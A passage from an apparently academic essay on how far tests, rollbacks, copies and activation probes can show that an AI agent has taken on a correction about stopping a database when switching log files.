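No number of tests can rule out every other explanation. An agent that followed the rule "if the conversation mentions switching log files, stop the database only for an upgrade" would do well on most of the jobs in the table without believing anything about what the switch command does. A test with the failing command would expose that rule, but a rule with another exception added could pass that test too. The equivalence theorem of Yamin and colleagues has the same limit.

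One could reply that we also credit people with knowledge without checking every case. An administrator who explains the switch command to a new colleague might assume the colleague knows it after watching them use it once or twice. Hase and colleagues (2021) make a related point when they argue that strict definitions of belief exclude many beliefs that people hold.

This reply is right about the standard of proof, but it leaves out how much the administrator already knows about people. A colleague who used the command correctly today won't forget it completely when the conversation ends, and usually won't conclude from one explanation that no database ever needs to stop. Because agents fail in ways that people rarely do, a few observations of an agent justify a narrower conclusion than the same observations of a colleague.

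A user can test an agent in ways that are impossible with a colleague. They can return it to the moment before the correction and see what it would have done without it. They can also question separate copies and, if the weights are available, examine the activations. These tests can give better evidence about whether the correction caused the change than anyone could get about a person.

These advantages have limits. The provider of a closed model may replace it between tests. Inspection can also give false reassurance. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, ordinary probes classified many claims introduced by prompting as true, even though the models soon abandoned those claims when challenged.

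The evidence supports only claims that specify an instance, where the correction is placed, and a range of jobs. After the correction, this instance stopped the database in 2 of 20 runs, so its rate on further runs of the same job is probably between 3% and 30%. Copies without the correction behaved differently, so the correction caused the change. The instance will probably also apply the correction to jobs that closely resemble the tested ones, but may apply it too widely. New sessions will usually follow the correction if they load the instruction file.

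It would be wrong to say that the agent has learned it needn't stop the database, because in a new session without the file, it stops the database in 18 of 20 runs. An interpretationist could defend the claim that this instance believes switching the log file closes the old logs, provided that the instance also responds correctly when the command fails. A representationalist would still want evidence that the instance has an internal state with that content and that this state affected the plan.
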